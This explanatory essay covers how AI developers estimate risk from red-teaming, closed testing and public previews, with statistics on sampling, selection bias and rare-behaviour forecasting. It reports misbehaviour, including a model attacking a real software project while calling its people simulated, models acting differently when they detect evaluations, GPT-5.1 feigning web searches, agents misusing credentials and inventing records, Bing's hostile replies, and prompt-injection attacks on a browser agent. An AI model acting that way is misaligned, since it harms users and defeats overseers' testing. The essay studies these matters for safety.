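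More attempts reveal still more. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 random attempts per question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. A red teamer who stops after one refusal has learned only that the model doesn't usually comply.

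Innocent changes of wording can also affect how often a model answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions without trying to get round the safeguards. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully about once in a million attempts, but would answer one paraphrase of it harmfully 19% of the time. Two testers could therefore ask nearly the same question and report opposite results.

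### What experts change

Because red teamers look for the conditions in which a model fails, they can be much more likely than ordinary users to find a given problem. Nielsen and Landauer's data included an automated telephone service for moving money between accounts. On average, a non-specialist found 22% of its problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface 60%. At these rates, two specialists who knew the interface type would find more problems than five non-specialists.

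Expertise can also make a clean result more informative. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a result should shift the odds between two beliefs about a model. If 520 standard prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

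Suppose a skilled team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. Getting the same evidence from standard prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break safe models 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and both would be hard to measure for a real red team. Judging what a team's failure means requires knowing its success rates against both dangerous and safe models.

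None of this measures how often users will meet a flaw. If an expert finds a jailbreak on the 200th attempt, the flaw exists, but 1 in 200 is that expert's success rate with that method. Perhaps nobody else will ever think of it, or someone will post it online and thousands of people will use it within days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deliberate searches can find behaviour too rare to arise in practice, and can miss behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

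OpenAI's data illustrate the difference. The company reports how often new models fail on a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues checked whether these failure rates predicted if a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in real use. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the failure rates correctly predicted the direction in seven, about what chance would produce. For example, GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, but in real conversations it helped with violent wrongdoing about half as often as GPT-5 did. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the prompts may still be very useful for finding flaws to fix.

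### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a test. Their method uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to it with the behaviour in question. If a model refuses 100 prompts, some may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting the behaviour and others a one-in-a-hundred chance, but simply counting how often the behaviour occurred treats them all alike.

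The researchers measured this probability for each of a few hundred prompts, kept the ten highest and studied how the probability rises towards the most dangerous prompts. They found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability one would expect tends to shrink in magnitude by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and continuing the pattern gives about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could thus predict that some prompts would succeed at a larger scale even if every test prompt had failed.

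To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts that were too low, which are the dangerous kind, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

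These results are good for such a hard problem, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been huge. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold.

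The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. This was true in the experiment, where one model wrote all the prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could take test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put more capable models to new uses. A forecast based on unusual beta users, however precise, would apply only to similar users.

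Later work has made parts of this easier. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, count them, and then correct mathematically for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and such estimates can replace the exact-sentence shortcut in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. However, the method requires the model's weights, which outside testers of a closed model seldom have. The experiments also covered only small models that don't reason before answering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way of sampling a model's internal activity, intended for precise estimates of individual rare events rather than forecasts for a whole release.

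Williams and colleagues used real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model as test prompts. They removed the last answer from each and had the new model write its own. An automated grader then looked for misbehaviour. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven of them. A simulation of this kind would also have caught GPT-5.1's new habit of sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, before the model was released.

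The method's worst forecast was for the same habit. The forecast was 1.7 occurrences per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which better engineering might remove. Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for most of the behaviours that had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

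A simulation can draw on far more people than an early-access program can, but developers can't ask those people to try anything new, because it reuses their conversations with the old model. The study also left out business customers, API traffic and anything with an attached file. Only the developer has recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of common problems.

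Even very large samples can miss rare problems. If a problem did not appear in about 700,000 real conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about four per million. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold, about 29 per million, because they assumed that their automated audit would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

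## What do selection effects hide?

Recruiting more testers can fix a small sample but not selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people observed differ from the people one wants to know about. A program with 100,000 software engineers would still be a poor guide to what happens when a lonely teenager talks to the model every night.

To see why, sort everyone into kinds of user, such as programmers, students and people who talk to the model for company. Let r₁ be the share of the first kind who run into some problem, r₂ the share of the second kind, and so on. If t₁, t₂ and so on are these kinds' shares of the testers, and u₁, u₂ and so on their shares of the users, then:

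Rate among testers = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + t₃r₃ + …

Rate among users = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + u₃r₃ + …

The problem's rate among testers and its rate among users after release are both averages of the rates for each kind of user, weighted by that kind's share of the group. Neither average depends on the number of testers. The two will agree if each kind of user makes up the same share of both groups, or if the problem is equally common in every kind, as a random glitch would be.

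Now suppose a problem does depend on the user. It affects 5% of heavy emotional users, who rely on the model for comfort, and 0.1% of everyone else. Suppose also that these heavy users are 1% of testers but 10% of all users. The problem would then affect about 0.15% of testers (0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1%) and 0.59% of all users (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%), which is about four times as high.

With 100,000 testers in the same mix, the developer would see about 150 cases and calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13% to 0.17%. The extra testers would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The error could also be larger. If only heavy emotional users had the problem, the rate among testers would be one-tenth of the true rate, because that group's share of testers is one-tenth of its share of users.

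### Reweighting

A developer can multiply each tester's result by u/t for that kind of user, much as pollsters who interview too few young people give each young person's answer more weight. In the example, each heavy emotional user would count ten times and each of the other testers about 0.91 times. This would work fairly well with 30,000 testers. About 15 of the 300 heavy emotional users among them would have the problem, and the corrected estimate would usually fall between 0.35% and 0.85%.

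A program with 300 testers would include only three such people, and there is an 86% chance that none of them has the problem. In that case, even if the developer knew the 0.1% rate for everyone else exactly, its corrected estimate would be 0.09%, less than a sixth of the true rate of 0.59%. If one of the three has the problem, the estimate would be about 3.4%, nearly six times the true rate. No possible result would give an estimate close to 0.59%. The method is right only on average over many hypothetical programs, and the developer has the result of just one.

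If the group includes no heavy emotional users, the developer has no results from them to multiply. It can say only that the overall rate lies between 0.09%, if none of those users would have the problem, and 10.09%, if all of them would. It could assume that they are like everyone else, but the test was supposed to find out whether they are.

Reweighting also requires knowing which differences matter and how common each kind of user is. Google could correct for the age, region and profession of its Gemini testers, but not for loneliness, which applicants don't report. Even if they did, lonely people who apply to test an unfinished product may differ from those who wouldn't.

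### How real use compares

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to classify messages from about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for about 77% of use. Tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

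Early testers' interests often differ from those of other users. Three of the four companies that Anthropic featured as early testers of Claude Opus 4.6 tried it on software. That focus may match Claude's users better than ChatGPT's, since Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute part of the difference in programming use between the two assistants to who uses them, so one company's customers can be a poor guide to another's.

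Testers also differ from ordinary users in age and education. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 red team leaned towards people with advanced education, whereas nearly half of adults' ChatGPT messages came from people under 26. ChatGPT's early public users also differed from later ones. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48%.

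Some of these differences may matter less than they appear to. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), compared the topics that men and women in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan discussed with ChatGPT. None of the differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Balancing a group of testers by gender might therefore change its findings very little, although this result does not prove that men and women use ChatGPT alike.

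Timing can matter as much as who the testers are. The work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits. The earliest users' mix of work and other messages stayed close to everyone else's throughout, so they would have been a fair sample in this respect. But a test that ended in June 2024 would still have given a misleading picture of 2025. Use also shifted in the four-country study, where writing and technical help dominated non-work conversations at first, and practical guidance and information-seeking grew later.

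Conversations that people volunteer can differ from typical ones. WildChat is a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them for research. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that Australian conversations in WildChat were more work-related than ChatGPT use worldwide, and included more writing, more self-expression and less practical guidance. These differences may be due partly to volunteering and partly to the users being Australian, but the comparison cannot separate the two.

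A developer has both its testers' prompts and its users' later conversations, but published comparisons of the two are hard to find. The closest substitute comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast its misbehaviour. They estimated that, with a perfect simulation of the real product, using conversations from the previous model's users would have made their forecast for any tracked behaviour wrong by at most about 2.5-fold. Replaying WildChat conversations, which were older and came from volunteers, also gave a usable rough forecast.

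This is an argument against worrying too much about selection, since conversations with a somewhat unrepresentative group of users seem to be a decent guide to fairly common problems. But Williams and colleagues had a very large supply of ordinary conversations, which probably included at least a few from most kinds of adult user, while a group of 300 invited testers can leave out some kinds entirely.

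### Who and what is missing

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. The table below applies its percentages to a random group of 300 users and to the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in July 2025.

| Possible signs in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | Expected number in a random 300 | Chance that the 300 include nobody | Number among 700 million |
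|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.21 | 81% | 490,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.45 | 64% | 1.05 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.45 | 64% | 1.05 million |

A randomly chosen group would need about 4,300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The model might also respond well to that person but badly to another with similar signs.

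OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in the method can alter the figures considerably. But the conclusion for small groups would hold even if the true percentages were three times as high, because a random sample of 300 people would still include fewer than two from each row on average.

Early-access groups probably include even fewer people in crisis than a random sample of users would. Someone in the middle of a manic episode is unlikely to complete an application and sign a confidentiality agreement. A responsible developer would also hesitate to give that person an unfinished model. Recruiting harder is therefore not an acceptable way to fill this gap.

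Early access programs that require a profession, a contract or a $100 subscription exclude nearly all children. Adults can type the questions a 12-year-old might ask, but they can't easily tell which answers the child would believe. The study of real ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it left out users who gave their age as under 18. It also left out banned accounts and deleted conversations, which probably removed some people who were misusing ChatGPT and some who were embarrassed by what they had asked.

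Languages multiply the number of things to test. GPT-4o's red teamers spoke 45 languages, and Chatterji and colleagues sort requests into 24 categories. That makes 1,080 combinations for just over 100 testers, not counting differences in users' age or state of mind. Most combinations are probably unremarkable, but a developer can't know in advance which ones aren't. ChatGPT use has also grown relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries, so the mix of languages is probably changing.

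Red teamers have trouble imitating criminals who have money at stake. A red teamer paid for an afternoon's work stops at the end of it, whether or not the attack has succeeded. A fraudster who earns nothing until an attack succeeds, but can then repeat it on thousands of victims, may find a month of failed attempts worthwhile. Criminals also share methods, so their success rate can rise sharply after release. A weighted average that uses the pre-release rate would then be wrong even if the developer had guessed the number of criminals correctly.

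Short programs also leave out people who have confided in one assistant for months and are in effect a different kind of user from newcomers. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in every sign-up cohort gradually sent more messages per day. The researchers attribute this partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering new uses.

OpenAI tests long conversations, and reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult ones about self-harm and suicide. Length matters, as Microsoft learned when Bing Chat behaved strangely in long sessions, but even a very long conversation can be over in a day.

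Testers tend to report their first reactions, which can mislead a developer about how people will feel later. A flattering answer can please a tester at first but become tiresome or harmful within weeks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes an update that the company withdrew because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

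Some effects do not exist until many people use a model at once. Suppose a model always makes the same small mistake when it explains photosynthesis. Each student sees one plausible answer, and a teacher notices the pattern only after marking 30 copies of it. Job applications could become similar in the same way, which would affect even employers who never used the model. Reweighting can't reveal such effects, because no tester has experienced them.

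### When a model recognises a test

Even with the right people, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently during it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respected the warnings it came across.

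The six models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases but only 5% to 24% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

A model's inference about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those where they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection. This makes sense, because a model trying to resist planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models they were being evaluated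 made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

Six models are a small sample, and the researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its success rates were wrong. OpenAI expects this problem to grow because more capable models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that look planted.

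A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while describing the people involved as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

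As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, though the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question's wording.

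Many early-access testers get to know a model by asking it questions. The model may give an excellent answer when a tester asks what it would do in a delicate situation, but behave quite differently when a customer gives it a difficult 10-hour job.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised a possible test of its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Good conduct deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, but they recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated. This rule is sensible because Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that its setting was simulated.

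These experiments did not address whether models treat early testers differently from later users. They used artificial tests, whereas much early access consists of real work. A contract that a lawyer needs to review probably contains far fewer signs of a test than a red teamer's tenth request for a bomb recipe. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned a test about as rarely in replayed ChatGPT conversations as in live ones, which suggests that realistic requests make tests harder to recognize. But a model could still pick up other clues during early access, such as unfinished tools.

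### Finding a flaw and measuring its frequency

Developers often choose unrepresentative testers on purpose, and they can be right to do so. The invented problem from the start of this section shows why. Here are three ways to choose 300 people to look for it:

| Group of 300 | Heavy emotional users in the group | Chance of seeing the problem at least once | Average rate the group would show |
|---|---|---|---|
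| The original mix of testers | 3 | 36% | 0.15% |
| A typical random sample of users | 30 | 84% | 0.59% |
| Heavy emotional users only | 300 | Almost 100% | 5% |

The group least representative of users is the most likely to find the problem, but its results make the problem look more than eight times as common as it is among users.

The same reasoning justifies inviting virologists and professional hackers. A flaw that could help someone kill thousands of people matters even if only one user in 100 million would find it, and a random sample of the public would almost certainly miss it. Selecting experts becomes a mistake only when somebody treats their success rate as the public's risk, or assumes a problem is rare in everyday use because few experts reported it.

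Sampling a company's own staff is less useful for either purpose. OpenAI monitors how its models behave during internal work, but acknowledges that this work reflects its researchers' habits and may not show how the models behave in other settings. It also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures too rare to show up in ordinary use, adjusting the task after each attempt. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. The number of failures found depends on how hard the agents search, so it can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter the same behaviour.

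A deliberately biased set of cases can show whether a new model does better than an old one, but not how often either fails in ordinary use. More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's 2025 work on mental health, for example by writing ideal answers and rating ChatGPT's. OpenAI also tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In one set of more than 1,000 about mental health, an automated grader approved 27% of answers from the previous GPT-5 model and 92% from the updated one. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic, so they do not mean that the earlier model answered 73% of distressed users badly.

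The improvement in tests was a better guide to real use than the error rate could be. Failures fell by 89% in the mental health test and by an estimated 65% in real conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were 61% in the test and 65% in real use, and for emotional reliance they were 94% and 80%. These results carried over to real use much better than those from OpenAI's challenging prompts did in the study by Williams and colleagues. This is probably because OpenAI was trying to fix the behaviour it was measuring, so a large improvement was easy to detect both in the tests and in real use.

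## What does a public research preview add to closed testing?

A research preview can reach people no company would think to invite, who use the model for their own purposes. But the model's faults also affect real users, who may have trusted its answers.

Most previews have a label such as "preview" or "beta" so that users expect faults, and a waitlist or usage cap to limit how many people encounter a fault before the developer notices it. Developers usually collect opinions through feedback buttons and keep conversation logs, which can reveal problems that users didn't recognise. They also usually run the model on their own servers, so they can quickly change the system or switch it off.

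These features depend on one another. A million logged conversations are of little use until someone decides what to look for, and users' complaints often suggest where to start. The power to withdraw a model helps only if complaints reach someone with the authority to withdraw it.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it already knew many of the model's weaknesses. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that ChatGPT invented plausible answers, was too wordy, guessed what people meant instead of asking, and sometimes obeyed harmful instructions. It wanted the public to find problems it didn't know about, especially harmful answers that came up in ordinary use. Red teamers are badly placed to find these because their job is to provoke the model. Users could rate answers and report mistakes by the content filter, and a feedback contest offered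 up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's API.

Scrapbox's *ChatGPT* reproduces a notice from the app in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "free research preview". OpenAI warned of false and offensive answers, and asked people not to share sensitive information because its trainers might read their conversations. It also said the system was "not intended to give advice".

OpenAI learned early how many people wanted a chatbot when a million signed up for ChatGPT in five days. Its own staff had been unimpressed, and the company had shelved the project that autumn before changing its mind, according to press reports collected by the programmer Willison (2025). OpenAI's Nick Turley told the podcast BG2Pod that the company had planned to wind ChatGPT down after a month. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on ChatGPT, later said that people who build these models forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.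 More testing by the same staff would not have corrected that.

The "research preview" label made sense for a demonstration that might last a month, but less so as people came to rely on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance was among its three most common uses by 2025, despite the original warning about advice. OpenAI now counts 1.2 billion weekly users, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

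OpenAI has kept using the term for other products. In 2026 it released "workspace agents", which carry out shared tasks for teams, as a research preview for businesses and schools. They were free until 6 May, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT workspace agents in preview, free until May 6*, so the label seems to have served partly as an introductory offer. The label indicates that a product may change, but gives very little information about how risky it is or what the developer hopes to learn.

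### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, that included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. People joined through a waitlist, and the preview covered 169 countries.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs up in the first week. Testers liked the citations, complained about out-of-date sports scores and asked for new features such as booking flights.

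Some testers had stranger experiences. In one conversation, the chatbot refused to list showings of the latest *Avatar* film, insisting that the year was still 2022. It then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023). In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

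Microsoft traced such replies to long sessions, usually of 15 or more questions. It thought the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft expected that most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting. It also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using a search engine's chatbot for "social entertainment".

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited people to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. It said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many testers still asked for longer chats. The following week, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and said it would start testing a choice of tones, from precise to creative.

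The cap shows why developers like previews. Microsoft could reduce a worldwide problem within days, without retraining the model. But the cap worked by preventing the conversations in which the problem occurred, so while it lasted, Microsoft could learn almost nothing from the preview about how the chatbot behaved by the twentieth question.

### Why the approval rate missed the problem

Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* specified that the 71% figure referred to "search and answers", so the figure did not measure long conversations. A user could approve of Bing's answer about train times without knowing what happened to people who chatted with it for two hours.

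Even an approval rate covering all answers would have fallen only slightly if very long conversations had gone badly. Suppose that 1% of all ratings came from such conversations and that all of them were thumbs down. If people approved of 71.7% of the other answers, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 71.7%, or about 71%, which is less than one percentage point lower. Microsoft could easily have attributed such a small drop to a week of poor answers about sports scores.

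An average also hides how serious a fault is, since a wrong score and a declaration of love to a married man each count as one thumbs-down. Some people may have given the declarations a thumbs-up because they found them funny.

The Bing preview's main advantage over closed testing was that its users had different habits. Very long conversations were not especially rare, so Microsoft would not have needed a million people to discover that some users talked to Bing for hours. If 1% of conversations had at least 50 messages, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including one. Not all of these long conversations would have gone wrong, and Microsoft spoke of only "a handful of cases". But Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that its internal tests would not typically include such long and intricate chats. Its testers were probably using Bing as a search engine, which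 is what Microsoft had built.

### The warnings from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had already tested a chatbot with the public, and someone had complained.

Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. A user named Deepa Gupta wrote that the chatbot had become rude when she compared it to a robot called Sofia, and that it had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled what testers saw in February 2023.

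When Gupta threatened to report Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Complaints about the chatbot were largely ignored for three months. A customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand them and asked whether they were about Bing, according to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Another user had written that the bot needed to be removed or completely fixed. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, at first tweeted that Sydney had spent a year in several markets without any such complaints. He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked a few.

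Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft before the launch about inaccurate or bizarre replies. In a 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new model in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He said that when the board heard Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

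Microsoft denied that its tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But in 2026, after a New Yorker investigation, it confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

The significance of the missed warning depends on which model the Indian users had. Complaints about an early GPT-4 would have been a much better guide to what Bing would do in February than complaints about an older, unrelated model, because Bing Chat also ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's confirmation makes it more likely that the users had an early GPT-4, but it does not establish which model Gupta was using.

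The Indian tests already had real users, but the February preview added journalists and people with large online followings, whose complaints Microsoft could not overlook. Publicity brought problems to Microsoft's attention, as the feedback system should have done. But it is an unreliable substitute for that system, because a chatbot that professes love will get more coverage than one that misreads financial reports, regardless of which does more harm.

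### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, in-house before offering it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The tests included 123 cases of prompt injection, covering 29 kinds of attack. New safeguards roughly halved the success rate, to 11.2%. In one successful attack, a fraudulent email led Claude to delete the user's messages. Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that exploit browser features, and the safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero.

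Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode in which Claude asks for permission less often. Ordinary users who read these requests before approving them should therefore have been safer than the figures suggest.

The tests measured how often an attack succeeds once Claude encounters it, but could not measure how often people's browsing leads Claude to one. The overall risk is the product of these two rates. Suppose one browsing session in 100,000 contains an attack and 11.2% of attacks succeed. About one session in 890,000 would then include a successful attack. If each of the 1,000 testers used the extension ten times a day, one successful attack would occur across the whole group roughly every three months, and the affected tester might not notice it.

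The real figure is unknown, and a preview is a good way to start estimating it. But the estimate would probably be too low for a wider release. Anthropic advised testers to begin with trusted sites, and criminals also have little reason to plant attacks for an extension with 1,000 users compared with one that has millions.

Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. By then Anthropic was testing against a tougher simulated attacker, which could adapt its approach and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Improved safeguards reduced this attacker's success rate against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 10.7% to 2.0%. Opus 4.5 with the same safeguards had the lowest rate, 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

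This is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell how much came from the preview. Anthropic credited training on simulated web pages, better detection of malicious text and continual probing by expert red teamers. It gave no example of an attack that any of the 1,000 testers encountered. Their experience may have helped improve the detection, as Anthropic intended, but the company published only the results of its own tests.

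Two days before the preview, Willison wrote that he expected browser extensions of this kind to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. When the preview began, he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. His objection is difficult to answer with any preview, because a determined attacker could still succeed after a few months without reported attacks. Attacks on early users may simply have been uncommon or gone unnoticed.

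### Selection by price

The beta was open to everyone on Anthropic's Max plan, which cost at least $100 a month. The number of testers could grow, but the price still limited who could take part.

Other developers also give new features to their highest-paying customers first. After closed testing, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. OpenAI first offered Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares a personal briefing overnight, only to people paying $200 a month. An OpenAI executive said the company would "learn and improve from early use" before offering it more widely. But Jacobs notes in *OpenAI rolls out Pulse, personalized reports from ChatGPT* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also blamed limited server capacity for keeping such features in the top tier. Charging more is a convenient way to ration computing power, whether or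 not the people who pay are informative testers.

People who pay $100 or more a month usually expect the product to save them time or earn them money. Those who find it useless tend to cancel, so the remaining users are likely to be more satisfied than the people who first tried it. Some mistakes also do less harm to wealthier users, such as an agent wrongly spending $80, which could be a poorer user's food money for the week.

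OpenAI's always-on agents, Dots, are an example of access at a lower price. Each has its own cloud computer and can work on tasks after the user leaves. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, and they had a few problems in the live demonstration, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reported that individuals needed a plan costing at least $100 a month, and that users on those plans in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait.

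Meta had launched a rival agent, Muse, three weeks earlier with a free tier. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) described Muse as a product for everyday people and small businesses, and Dots as one for professionals and developers. Meta's early users probably varied more in income than OpenAI's but came from fewer countries, since Muse was available only in the United States and Canada.

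On 19 November OpenAI announced a test of its Dots personal agents with a small group of subscribers to its $20 Plus plan. It opened Dots to all Plus subscribers on 2 December and added the European countries it had left out. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported a new screen where people could see what their agent was doing and stop it. Users still had to delete the whole agent to delete a single memory. Dots could also now sign in to websites through password managers, and Plus subscribers in the United States could let them make purchases.

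OpenAI may have added the new screen because early users couldn't follow what their agents were doing, but it presented the screen only as a feature. The launch coverage described no failures that the $100 subscribers had found in nine weeks. Engadget's writer had used a Dot for a few weeks without reaching any usage limits, which is little evidence about safety.

OpenAI lowered the price, added countries and changed the product at almost the same time. If complaints then rose, it would be hard to tell whether new users or new features were responsible. The sample is also still selective, because a $20 plan leaves out roughly eleven in twelve users. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers among its 1.2 billion weekly users.

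### Testing on the public

Critics object that previews turn the public into an unpaid test group. For Dots and Claude for Chrome, the testers were even paying the developer.

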